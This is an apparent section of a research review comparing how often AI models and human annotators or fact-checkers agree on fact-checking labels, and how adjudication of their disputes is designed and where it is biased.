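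The annotators could also mark a verdict as uncertain, or mark a neutral passage as relevant to the claim. If any annotator did either, the researchers put that pairing of claim and passage in an "uncertain" group, which held 26,680 of the 51,369 pairings. Alpha in the "certain" group was 0.815, but this overstates agreement because about three-quarters of the group's passages got only neutral verdicts. Most of those passages got just two verdicts, since the researchers collected more only if one of the first two was supporting or refuting. On pairings with at least five verdicts, alpha was 0.553 in the certain group and 0.206 in the uncertain group.

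Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, found a similar pattern with longer texts. They took 560 claims from a language model's answers to questions about the news. Four freelancers, who had passed a screening test, checked every claim against nine or ten articles, and one of the researchers labelled the claims too. Alpha was 0.49 overall, and it was much lower where anyone had reported being uncertain:

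| Study | Nobody uncertain | At least one annotator uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues, five or more verdicts | 0.553 | 0.206 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The columns are more useful to compare than the rows, because the two studies used different labels and claims. In both studies, asking annotators whether they are sure is an easy way to find claims on which they are likely to disagree, but it doesn't find all of them. Agreement was far from perfect even when nobody had expressed doubt.

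Professional fact-checkers may not agree with each other any more often. In *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checking requests on X, they agreed on 64.0% of 100 posts. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study, in which they agreed on 59.3% of 188 posts.

### Mistakes and fair readings

Some disagreements come from mistakes that an annotator would correct after a second look, such as missing a sentence or misunderstanding the instructions. In other cases, both annotators could look again and reasonably keep their labels, because the claim or the evidence has more than one fair reading.

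One of the claims in AmbiFC was that Gibraltar coins "can be used in the UK". According to the passage, the coins have the same size, weight and metal as British ones and occasionally turn up in circulation in Britain. One annotator labelled the passage as supporting the claim, four as neutral and two as refuting it. The passage supports the claim if "can" means that a shopkeeper might well take the coin, but not if it means that the coin is legally valid. Another claim was that you cannot have a skunk as a pet, and according to its passage, skunks are legal pets in Britain. Five of seven annotators labelled that passage as refuting the claim, although the claim doesn't specify a country.

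However, annotators can disagree about a passage even when the facts aren't in dispute. Annotators split five to two on whether Steve Carell would appear in season 9 of *The Office*, given a passage that mentioned his cameo in the series finale. The answer depends on whether the finale was part of season 9, which anyone could look up, but the annotators had only the passage.

Glockner and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 annotation tasks and corrected 3.2% of them for breaking the guidelines. The rate across all tasks may be lower, because they reviewed careless annotators more often. Unless the reviewers missed many errors, errors this rare can't explain the low agreement (an alpha of 0.206).

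They also looked for features of language that were associated with disagreement. In a sample of 384 items, agreement was lowest where the verdict depended on a vague word, on a detail that the claim left out (such as the country in the skunk example), or on what was only likely given the passage. These and a few other features, including the length of the text and the presence of a negation, explained about 37% of the variation in agreement. However, a single researcher classified nearly all of the items.

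The annotators also marked which sentences counted as evidence. On passages that had drawn conflicting verdicts, alpha for these marks was 0.264 among all annotators and 0.565 among those who had given the same verdict, so people who reached different verdicts tended to rely on different sentences. This could happen because the passages had two fair readings, or because some annotators overlooked a sentence.

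Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed their own disagreements and found both mistakes and reasonable differences of interpretation, but they don't say how many there were of each. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that 9.1% of the items in a sample from 14 benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label.

### What a single label leaves out

Most datasets publish one label per claim, usually the one that most annotators chose. Majority voting usually removes careless mistakes, but it also removes reasonable minority readings. A claim on which all five annotators agreed looks identical in the published dataset to one on which they split three to two, and a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong. In AmbiFC's test set, keeping a single label per claim-evidence pair would discard 6.6% of the annotators' verdicts in the certain group and about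 a third in the uncertain group.

Glockner and colleagues instead keep the whole distribution of labels, so the Gibraltar claim becomes 14% supporting, 57% neutral and 29% refuting. They score a model partly by how closely its probabilities match this distribution. Because the distribution includes annotators' mistakes as well as their fair readings, one of their measures counts only labels that at least 20% of annotators chose. This removes the single "supporting" vote on the Gibraltar claim. When a claim has exactly five annotators, however, one vote is 20%, so one annotator's mistake can still be counted.

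How well a model could do also depends on whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or because a claim has more than one fair reading. Suppose two people each label 90% of claims correctly, with only two labels to choose from, and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82% of claims, but a model that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%. So when disagreements are mistakes, a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. But if five annotators split three to two over fair readings of a claim, no single label can match more than three of them.

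## How closely do model labels match those of experts?

Studies have found that a model's labels match people's anywhere from just over half the time to nearly always. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) compared two chatbots on X with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's bot's matched 57.7% of the time. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports a much higher agreement, a kappa of 0.946 between three models' labels and three students'. Better models probably don't explain the difference, since *CAAFC* used fairly small open ones.

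Other comparisons fall in between. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labelled claims that reviewers had made about scientific papers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) examined answers in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited YouTube videos for its claims. Three models judged whether each video supported the claim. The table also includes *MUCH*, whose claims come from language models' answers to factual questions, and the PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues.

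| Study | Labeller model | Kind of claim | Evidence supplied | Labels | Humans | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?* | Grok's and Perplexity's bots | Posts on X | None | At least 3 | Professional fact-checkers | 54.5% and 57.7% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-4o | US political claims | None, or summaries of PolitiFact articles | 6, or abstain | PolitiFact's journalists | Macro-F1 0.27 without summaries, 0.90 with them |
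| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | Claims that cite a video | Transcript, title, description and date | 2 | Two annotators | 80.4% to 90.2% with one, 90.1% to 95.0% with the other |
| *MUCH* | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where they agreed | Claims from models' answers | Extracts from Wikipedia | 2 | Two annotators | Kappa 0.82 and 0.85 |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a person settling disagreements | Claims from peer reviews | Discussion between authors and reviewers | 4 | Two annotators trained in computer science | 90.3%, kappa 0.87 |
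| Eldifrawi and colleagues | Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, where they agreed | Claims from existing datasets | Google's AI summary of search results | 2 | Three master's students | Kappa 0.946 |

The last column mixes three measures, so the rows are only roughly in order. The studies also differ in almost every other column, and nobody has varied one feature at a time across all of them. But several studies contain comparisons that hold most things fixed, and these give a fair idea of what affects the figures.

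### The posts on X

Grok's result looks less bad given that the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0% of the posts. A bot that agreed with them as often as another fact-checker did would have scored about 64%. Grok scored 9.5 points below that and Perplexity's bot 6.3 points below, and both gaps were statistically significant.

Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its API did better, and their agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from 64%. But with only 100 posts, a real difference of several points could easily go undetected.

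Wack and Warren report that in the later version of the study, which covered 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap was 1.4 points, down from 9.5 in the earlier version, but more than half of that drop came from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often. Some of the rest may have come from testing a different product, if "Grok-3" means the developer version rather than the bot that replies on X.

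The two bots did not agree with each other much either. They gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. They gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6%, and differed less sharply on the remaining 34% or so.

### Evidence

DeVerna and colleagues tested models with and without evidence on 6,137 claims from 18 years of PolitiFact's archive. In the basic condition, the prompt gave the claim and the speaker's name but no date, so a claim about record unemployment could have come from 2009 or 2019. The model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or abstain. Guessing at random among the six would give a macro-F1 of about 0.17 at most, so the weakest standard models, at about 0.1, did no better than guessing.

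Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised every standard model's score, by between 0.26 (the smallest Llama model) and 0.66 (GPT-4o mini). Stanford's plain-language account of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports that the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Adding the summaries raised GPT-4o's score by 0.16 even when it could already search the web.

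These gains overstate how much evidence helps a model to judge, because the models could often copy PolitiFact's verdict.

Quelle and Bovet's earlier paper, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings. The models wrote their own Google queries, but the experiment removed PolitiFact's pages from the results, so the models couldn't copy the verdicts from those pages. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search helped when the models only had to choose between true and false. On the six ratings, accuracy was still low and erratic, ranging from 0% to 86%. Both models are several generations old, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the contrast suggests that much of the jump to 0.90 came from access to PolitiFact's verdicts.

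JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark, better shows how much evidence helps because its evidence did not come from fact-checks. Giving GPT-5.1 the passage that decides each claim raised its macro-F1 by 0.22, a large improvement but only about a third of the gain from PolitiFact's summaries.

The peer-review study shows that evidence can also change what a label means. At conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, reviewers comment on submitted papers and the authors reply. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues split reviewers' comments into 800 claims and labeled each one as supported, partially supported, not supported, or not determined. For example, a reviewer's claim that a new method beats every rival is partially supported if the method beats most of them.

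Every claim received two labels, one based on the discussion, where the authors might accept, dispute or correct a criticism, and one based on the paper alone. In both cases, two models proposed labels and a person resolved any differences between them.

The labels from the paper and those from the discussion matched on only 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%). Given how often each label occurs in each set, chance alone would produce a match on about 20%, so kappa is roughly 0.02. The labels from the paper include 359 marked "not determined", compared with 84 from the discussion. Knowing whether the authors accepted a criticism apparently gives almost no information about whether the paper supports it.

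The 90.3% agreement with humans is for the labels based on the discussion. One table in the paper attributes it to the other set, but the label counts in that table fit only the discussion. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues gave models the paper instead, none matched the human labels on more than 38% of the same 300 claims. GPT-5-mini, one of the two original labellers, matched at most 30% when given passages retrieved from the paper. Both tests used the same claims and human labels, so the different evidence is the most likely reason for a drop this large.

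### The number of labels

A model's accuracy depends partly on how many labels it can choose from. A random guess is right half the time with two equally common labels and a sixth of the time with six. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues, in which GPT-3 labeled nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims correctly when the researchers reduced the ratings to true and false. With all six ratings, accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated True to 47% on those rated Mostly True. Some of the difference comes from the better odds of guessing correctly between two labels, and the rest comes from near misses, such as calling a True claim Mostly True, which no longer count as errors when the two ratings are combined.

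The peer-review study gives enough detail to measure this effect at the high end. The final labels differed from the human ones on 29 of 300 claims:

| The two labels that differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported and partially supported | 10 |
| Partially supported and not supported | 10 |
| Supported and not supported | 3 |
| Not determined and any other label | 6 |

Twenty of the 29 disagreements are one step apart on the scale from supported to not supported. Counting those as matches raises agreement from 90.3% to 97.0%. Only three claims have opposite labels. Merging "partially supported" into "supported" would raise agreement only to 93.7%, because disagreements between "partially supported" and "not supported" would remain.

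The choice of labels changes agreement by several points here, but it can't explain the whole range of results, because agreement is higher in the study with four labels than in some of the comparisons with two.

Using only two labels can even make borderline claims more of a problem, because a slight difference in strictness counts as much as a complete misreading. In the audit of video citations, the models labelled each claim "supported" or one of six kinds of "unsupported", including "overstated" for claims that exaggerate what the video says. All six counted as "unsupported" in the comparison with people. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the first annotator on 18 of 102 claims, and it rejected 12 of these that the annotator accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute those 12 to the model's stricter view of overstatement. With a middle label, many of them might have been smaller disagreements.

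### Leaving out the hard claims

*MUCH* calculated its figures after removing the most difficult claims from its dataset. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled 34,145 claims as correct or incorrect, using extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page. The researchers then discarded every answer in which the two models disagreed on even one claim, which left 20,751 claims, or 60.8%.

| Who is compared | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
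|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 | 0.753 | 1, by design |
| One person with the other | 0.797 | 0.922 |
| The models' shared label with each person | Not measured | 0.821 and 0.848 |

Agreement between the two people rose from 0.797 to 0.922 after the filtering, which shows how much easier the remaining claims were. Nobody compared the models with people before the filtering, but their agreement would almost certainly have been lower. When two models disagree and there are only two labels, exactly one of them matches any given person, so the models' average agreement with people on those claims is 50%, however good the models are.

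Filtering is a sensible way to build a cleaner dataset, but the figures of 0.821 and 0.848 cover only the labels kept after filtering. A researcher who has a model label every claim in a collection shouldn't expect figures that high.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues kept their hard claims but had a person label them. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the discussion to label 800 claims and chose the same label for 480. For the other 320, a person saw both labels without being told which model had produced each, and chose one or supplied a third. The paper describes the labelling as automated, although a person decided 40% of the labels.

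In those decisions, the person sided with GPT-5-mini 158 times and with Claude 136 times, and rejected both labels 26 times. Alone, GPT-5-mini would therefore have matched the final labels on 638 claims (80%), and Claude on 616 (77%). These figures are probably generous, because they count every label the models agreed on as correct. Someone using a single model on similar material should expect accuracy nearer 80% than 90%.

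*CAAFC* describes a fact-checking system that Eldifrawi and colleagues built around Gemma 3 and ran on three datasets, including AVeriTeC. They looked for claims on which all three of their models gave the same label and the dataset gave a different one. They concluded that the dataset's evidence for these claims was out of date or incomplete. They then removed the claims and scored the system again, so the effect of the removal is easy to calculate.

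| Dataset | Claims | Removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 500 | 57 | 78.0% | 88% |
| CoverBench | 733 | 73 | 72.9% | 81% |
| FACTors | 5,000 | 245 | 87.0% | 91.4% |

The system labelled 390 of AVeriTeC's 500 claims correctly, or 78.0%. Dividing the same 390 by the 443 claims that remained after the deletions gives 88%. The calculation also works for the other two datasets, so the improvement is what would result from only removing claims the system got wrong. Deleting those claims was reasonable if the dataset's labels were wrong. But the three models that picked the claims to delete included the one the researchers were scoring, and a mistake shared by all three would have looked just like an error in the dataset.

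The choice of claims can also make agreement look worse than it is. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave their annotators about equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had called supported and unsupported. The second annotator agreed with all 50 of the supported labels and 46 of the 51 unsupported labels, or 95.0% overall. But only 3.7% to 18.7% of the 11,943 claims in the full dataset are unsupported, depending on which model judges them. If Gemini's share is in that range, agreement with this annotator over the whole dataset would be at least 98%. Most of the increase comes from having more easy claims, so 95% is the more useful figure for judging whether the model can spot an unsupported one.

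### What the humans had to do

The kappa of 0.946 comes from a check that Eldifrawi and colleagues ran on the roughly 375 claims they had removed. They asked three students to review 100 of these claims because their models were being used as evaluators while also being evaluated. The students had studied language technology but had no training for this task.

Each student saw a claim and two pieces of evidence, one from the dataset and one from Google's AI summary, without being told which was which. One piece supported the claim and the other refuted it. The student picked the better piece and then labelled the claim true or false using only that piece. The researchers compared the students' majority label with the label the three models had agreed on.

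In this design, choosing the evidence practically determines the label. The kappa was 0.979 for the choice of evidence and slightly lower for the labels, because the three students sometimes contradicted their own choice. One did this twice, another seven times and the third eleven times. The students did not have to search for evidence and could not decide that both pieces were poor.

The instructions also told the students to consider how recent the evidence was and whether it included all the necessary details. Google's summaries were newer and often much longer than the dataset's evidence, which was sometimes a single sentence. It is therefore unsurprising that the students preferred the summaries, and their preference is a weaker finding than three people independently researching 100 claims and reaching the same verdicts as the models.

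One of the paper's examples shows how newer evidence can mislead. The dataset labelled as true a claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks did not effectively protect the public from the coronavirus. According to Google's summary, in early 2020 he had discouraged the public from buying masks, and officials later reversed this guidance. All three models labelled the claim false, even though the reversal did not change what he had said before.

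Agreement on the 100 claims also depended on whose labels the models were compared with. If true and false labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.946 means that the models matched the students on about 97 of the 100 claims. They matched none of the dataset's original labels, because the researchers had selected claims on which the models and the dataset disagreed.

In other studies, the humans had more evidence than the models. PolitiFact's journalists researched each claim, while the models in the basic condition saw only one statement and a name. For *MUCH*, the models received three extracts of about 120 tokens (somewhat under 100 words) each from a single Wikipedia page, but the annotators could consult any page. The remaining disagreements often involved claims that the supplied page could not settle, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect missing evidence.

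In the video audit, all three models agreed more often with the second annotator than with the first. GPT-5.2, for example, agreed with the second 94.1% of the time and with the first 82.4%. The reason for the gap is unclear. The first annotator may have been more lenient, but the two rates come from different sets of claims, so the first set may have contained more borderline cases. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of 49 claims that both labelled, which is consistent with either explanation.

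### How much of the range was already there between humans

Most of these studies also measured how often the humans agreed with each other. Setting the two figures side by side removes some of the effect of easy and hard tasks:

| Study | Model with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?*, 100 posts | 54.5% and 57.7% | 64.0% |
| The same study, 188 posts | 57.9% | 59.3% |
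| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 80.4% to 95.0% | 87.8% |
| *MUCH*, after filtering | Kappa 0.821 and 0.848 | Kappa 0.922 |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | Kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.96 |
| Eldifrawi and colleagues | Kappa 0.946 | Alpha 0.891 |

Agreement between humans varies almost as widely as agreement between models and humans, and the two tend to rise together. Professional fact-checkers disagree about posts on X far more often than two computer scientists disagree about what an author conceded in a discussion. Much of the difference in agreement between the chatbots on X and the models in the peer-review study therefore reflects the tasks.

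Models usually agree with people somewhat less than people agree with each other. *MUCH* describes its model labels as nearly as consistent with people's labels as people's are with each other, but kappa falls from 0.922 between people to between 0.82 and 0.85 between models and people, which means roughly twice as many disagreements. The gap can look small because kappa compresses differences near the top of its scale.

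In *CAAFC*, the models agreed with the students more closely than the students agreed with each other. This is partly because the comparison used the students' majority label, in which one student's mistake can be outvoted. The peer-review study also compared its labels with a consensus, but the figures for X appear to measure agreement with individual fact-checkers, which is a harder test.

A model's measured agreement with experts can depend on whether its labels are compared with one fact-checker's or with the majority verdict of several. Suppose three fact-checkers and a model each label 80% of claims correctly, with two labels to choose from, and make their mistakes independently. The model agrees with any one fact-checker on 68% of claims, which is also how often two fact-checkers agree. The majority of the three is right on about 90% of claims, and the model agrees with that majority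 on 74%, six points more than with a single fact-checker, even though the model hasn't changed.

Each PolitiFact claim has one published rating, and DeVerna and colleagues did not have a second group of journalists rate the claims, so the models' agreement with PolitiFact can't be compared with agreement between fact-checkers. A perfect score would require a model to reproduce every choice between, say, False and Pants on Fire, and nobody knows how close another experienced fact-checker would come.

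## When a model and a human disagree, who is right?

An agreement rate doesn't show which labeller is right when they differ. If a model matches PolitiFact on 70% of claims, the mismatches could all be the model's mistakes or all PolitiFact's. To find out, someone has to review the disputed claims and decide which label is right, a step researchers call adjudication.

Reviewing only the claims on which a model and a human disagree is enough to show which is more accurate. Suppose a model and an expert label 100 claims true or false and agree on 80. An adjudicator sides with the model on 12 of the other 20 and with the expert on 8. The model then has four more correct labels than the expert, however many of the 80 shared labels are wrong, because both get those claims wrong. But the review doesn't show how accurate either of them is. The model is right on 92 claims if all 80 shared labels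 are right, but on only 82 if 10 of them are wrong.

This reasoning assumes that every claim has one right label and that the adjudicator finds it. In practice, neither is guaranteed.

### GPT-4 against PolitiFact

Thibault and colleagues had GPT-4 search the web and judge claims from LIAR-New, a more recent dataset of claims that PolitiFact had checked. Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 claims on which the system had contradicted PolitiFact's label. For each one, they read the claim, the system's reasoning and PolitiFact's article, and recorded that the system was wrong, that it was not wrong, or that the matter was open to interpretation.

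Two reviewers, working separately, gave the same answer on 60 of the 100 claims, for a kappa of 0.36. On 38 of those 60, both thought the system was not wrong. They then discussed the other 40 and settled on one answer for each. In the final count, the system was not wrong on 55 claims and wrong on 30, and 15 were open to interpretation.

These proportions greatly affect the system's score. If it had matched PolitiFact on 70 of every 100 claims, the usual scoring would give it a 30% error rate. If only 30% of the mismatches were real errors, the actual rate would be 9%, with another 4 or 5% unclear.

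However, PolitiFact may also be right when the system's verdict is "not wrong". In April 2022, PolitiFact rated as Mostly True a claim that inflation had gone up every month of Joe Biden's presidency and had just hit another 40-year high. The system called it false using data from January 2024. Both verdicts are defensible if the claim has no date, but the system's is a mistake if the claim is judged as of April 2022. In another case, PolitiFact rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, but the text in the dataset doesn't mention the video.

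The reviewers also seem to have been generous to the system. They repeated the exercise on other datasets, and the paper defends some odd verdicts from them. The system rejected the claim "Vietnam is a place" because Vietnam is a country, and a headline offering "6 of the main differences between flu and coronavirus" because there are more than six. Most people would call both verdicts errors. On MM-COVID, a dataset of claims about the coronavirus, both reviewers thought the system was not wrong on 39 of 70 disputed claims and wrong on only 3. On FEVER, where they tested the older GPT-3.5, both thought it was not wrong on 38 out of 100 and wrong on 34.

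Thibault and colleagues also checked 100 LIAR-New claims on which the system had agreed with PolitiFact, which few studies of this kind do. Both reviewers found the system not wrong on 76, wrong on 1 and uncertain on 2. They disagreed with each other on the other 21, and on 5 of those one reviewer called the system wrong. This suggests that the system and PolitiFact rarely make the same error, although the reviewers saw an article and a model's explanation that both supported the same verdict, which makes errors hard to spot.

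The study is good evidence that scoring a system only against PolitiFact's labels counts many defensible answers as errors. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 checked facts better than PolitiFact's journalists, because many of the disputes came from a missing date or missing context, and the reviewers often disagreed with each other.

### Wrong labels and debatable ones

Seo and colleagues searched for wrong labels in a sample of 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a large Llama model) judged every item, and on about 40% of the items at least one of them disagreed with the benchmark's label. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the disagreeing model's explanation was complete, coherent and faithful. Only the 344 items whose explanations passed all three checks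 went to human reviewers.

Five of the authors reviewed the items, with two people on each. They saw the document, the statement and the model's explanation, and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both reviewers found nothing debatable, the item counted as mislabelled when both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model error when both judged it incorrect. All other items counted as ambiguous. The reviewers' answers matched on only 52.4% of items at first, so they rechecked the mismatches that might have been slips.

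They ended up with 117 mislabelled items, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous items, which they sorted by the main cause of the ambiguity:

| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document gives part of a person's name and the statement gives the full name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key word has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
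| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Nearly half of the disputes therefore had no clear winner. The models' side won the rest 117 to 68, but the selection of items favoured the models. People never reviewed roughly 350 disputed items, which kept their original labels because the dissenting explanation had failed a check. If all those labels were right, the models' side won about 17% of all disputes, not 34%. A single dissenter among four models was also enough to create a dispute, so the 117 to 68 result doesn't show how any one model performed.

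The study does support the claim that at least a few percent of these labels were wrong. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% (mislabelled plus ambiguous) to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out statements that seemed unverifiable, balanced the labels, and left most items uninspected. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) puts label errors at 6% to 21% in other datasets. When a model was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the human label was the mistaken one over two-thirds of the time, but the model was still often mistaken.

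Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones to make a cleaned benchmark, ClearFacts. The ambiguous items became a separate set, GrayFacts, with their original labels. They then compared nine models, leaving out the four that had helped to find the errors. These are the macro-F1 scores of the top five, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
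|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.760 (1) | 0.860 (1) | 0.267 (2) |
| MiniCheck | 0.734 (2) | 0.812 (5) | 0.309 (1) |
| o1 | 0.727 (3) | 0.854 (2) | 0.094 (6) |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning version | 0.708 (4) | 0.829 (3) | 0.087 (7) |
| Llama 70B, reasoning version | 0.697 (5) | 0.817 (4) | 0.111 (4) |

After the cleaning, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents, fell from second place to fifth. It went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind. Anyone choosing a model based on the original labels could have picked the wrong one.

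The GrayFacts scores look strangely low, since random guessing between two labels would score far above 0.094. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks have different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that GrayFacts includes only items whose labels a strong model had contradicted. Other strong models tend to contradict the same labels, so they score very badly, and MiniCheck does best because it is less like the models used to select the items.

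The same selection may exaggerate MiniCheck's fall. The corrections may well be right, but nobody checked the items where all four models agreed with the label. If the models and the label were both wrong on one of these items, MiniCheck still lost a point for getting it right. Leaving the four models out of the ranking only partly solves this, because o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar mistakes.

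### When the human checkers are wrong

People who review a model's labels make mistakes too. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) presents a dataset built from fact-checkers' articles about images. GPT-4o extracted details from each article, such as the verdict, the claim, and where and when the picture was supposedly taken. Pairs of crowd workers then checked the extracted details against the articles, for up to 20 articles from each of the 22 fact-checking organisations.

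Averaged over all the details, both workers accepted 75.8% of GPT-4o's labels, and at least one accepted 96.6%. A researcher who trusted every objection would have concluded that about a quarter of the labels were faulty. Geng and colleagues then checked the whole test set themselves and found that only 0.7% of the labels were wrong or partly wrong. In one case, GPT-4o had correctly labeled the event that an image was claimed to show as a protest in Kerala. Both workers rejected the label, apparently because they confused the claimed event with the real one, a protest in Dhaka.

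The workers weren't just careless, since the researchers had already excluded 33 of the 79 for failing attention checks. The task was tedious, with long articles and 17 details per article, and Geng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o understood it better than the workers did. The 0.7% may be a little low, because the researchers could see GPT-4o's answers while checking their own dataset. GPT-4o was copying out what fact-checkers had already established, so the result is no evidence that it can judge a claim better than people can. But it does show that an objection from one or even two crowd workers doesn't prove an error.

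*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar weakness in a task closer to fact-checking. GPT-4 and crowd workers both checked 100 chatbot answers to questions from a Reddit forum for factual errors. For 61% of the answers, they agreed on whether there was any error. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was only about 0.2.

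Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowd workers on 100 answers, and the two disagreed on 39. The researchers carefully checked 30 of those disputes and found that GPT-4 was right on 23 (77%). With so few answers, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 88%. If the same share held for all 39 disputes, GPT-4 was right on about 21 more of the 100 answers than the workers were, which is a large lead for a model that is now several generations old. But the researchers describe the workers as time-limited, so the result doesn't extend to a journalist who spends a day on a claim. It also doesn't show how accurate GPT-4 was overall, because nobody checked the 61 answers on which it agreed with the workers.

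### Does it matter if adjudicators see the model's reasoning?

The reviewers of LIAR-New and of the 14 benchmarks read the model's explanation before deciding. A good explanation can help them notice a sentence the original annotator missed, but it can also lead them to accept a doubtful reading.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries of news articles for anything the article didn't support. Two of the authors adjudicated 141 disputes from two datasets. They saw the original label, each model's reasons, and the exact words that a model objected to.

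When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset (71%) and 55 of 63 in the other (87%). But the result depended heavily on what the models had concluded:

| Both models' verdict, against the original label | Disputes | Adjudicators sided with the models |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains something unsupported | 44 | 43 (98%) |
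| The summary is fine | 40 | 27 (68%) |

Many of the 43 were probably real errors, since it is easy to confirm that a phrase is unsupported once someone has pointed it out. But the adjudicators had no fixed definition of an unsupported statement, and they may have applied a stricter one after seeing a specific accusation. Atasoy and colleagues note that the models' reasons can influence adjudicators.

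Their procedure also counted the models' labels if the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion. The final label was then the majority of five: the original, one from each model and one from each adjudicator. When both models' labels differed from the original, the models' label therefore always had a three-to-two majority.

In the study, Gemini's accuracy on the smaller dataset rose from 87.7% to 96.2% after adjudication, but the second figure is correct only if every label on which both models and the original annotators agreed was right. Any shared mistakes would lower it, but wouldn't change the comparison between Gemini and the original labels.

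There is little direct evidence of how much adjudicators' decisions depend on what they are shown. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled the sentiment and emotions of 40 text fragments, once with a model's labels visible and once without. They agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time when they could see its labels, and only slightly less often when they couldn't. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is tiny, and a label alone is less persuasive than an explanation. The crowd workers who checked the details GPT-4o extracted could also see its answers, yet they rejected far too many.

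A better method is to hide the model's answer from the adjudicators. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheaper model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. They took 990 items from three benchmarks and adjudicated all 163 on which at least one model had contradicted the label, mixed with 20 on which both had matched it. The adjudicators saw neither the labels nor the models' answers, and didn't know which items were in dispute.

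The HaluEval benchmark tests whether an answer is faithful to the evidence supplied with it. Both models contradicted its label on 26 items, and the adjudicators sided with the models on 24 of them. In 23 of those, the benchmark had labelled an answer hallucinated when the evidence supported it. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead.

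The other two benchmarks involve choosing the better of two answers, and on those the models did much worse against the labels. The table compares these results with those of the studies whose adjudicators saw the models' reasoning. For Atasoy and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, it includes only items where both models contradicted the label.

| Study | Saw the model's reasoning | For the model | For the original label | Undecided |
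|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibault and colleagues, LIAR-New | Yes | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Seo and colleagues | Yes | 117 | 68 | 159 |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Yes | 70 | 14 | No such option |
| Li and colleagues, HaluEval | No | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, RewardBench | No | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Li and colleagues, JudgeBench | No | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The models' best and worst results both come from blind adjudication, so persuasive explanations can't be the only reason adjudicators side with models. The quality of the original labels probably matters more. HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so its labels record what each answer was meant to be. If a "hallucinated" answer is actually supported, its label is wrong, and a model that labels it correctly has fixed an error in the dataset without outperforming a fact-checker.

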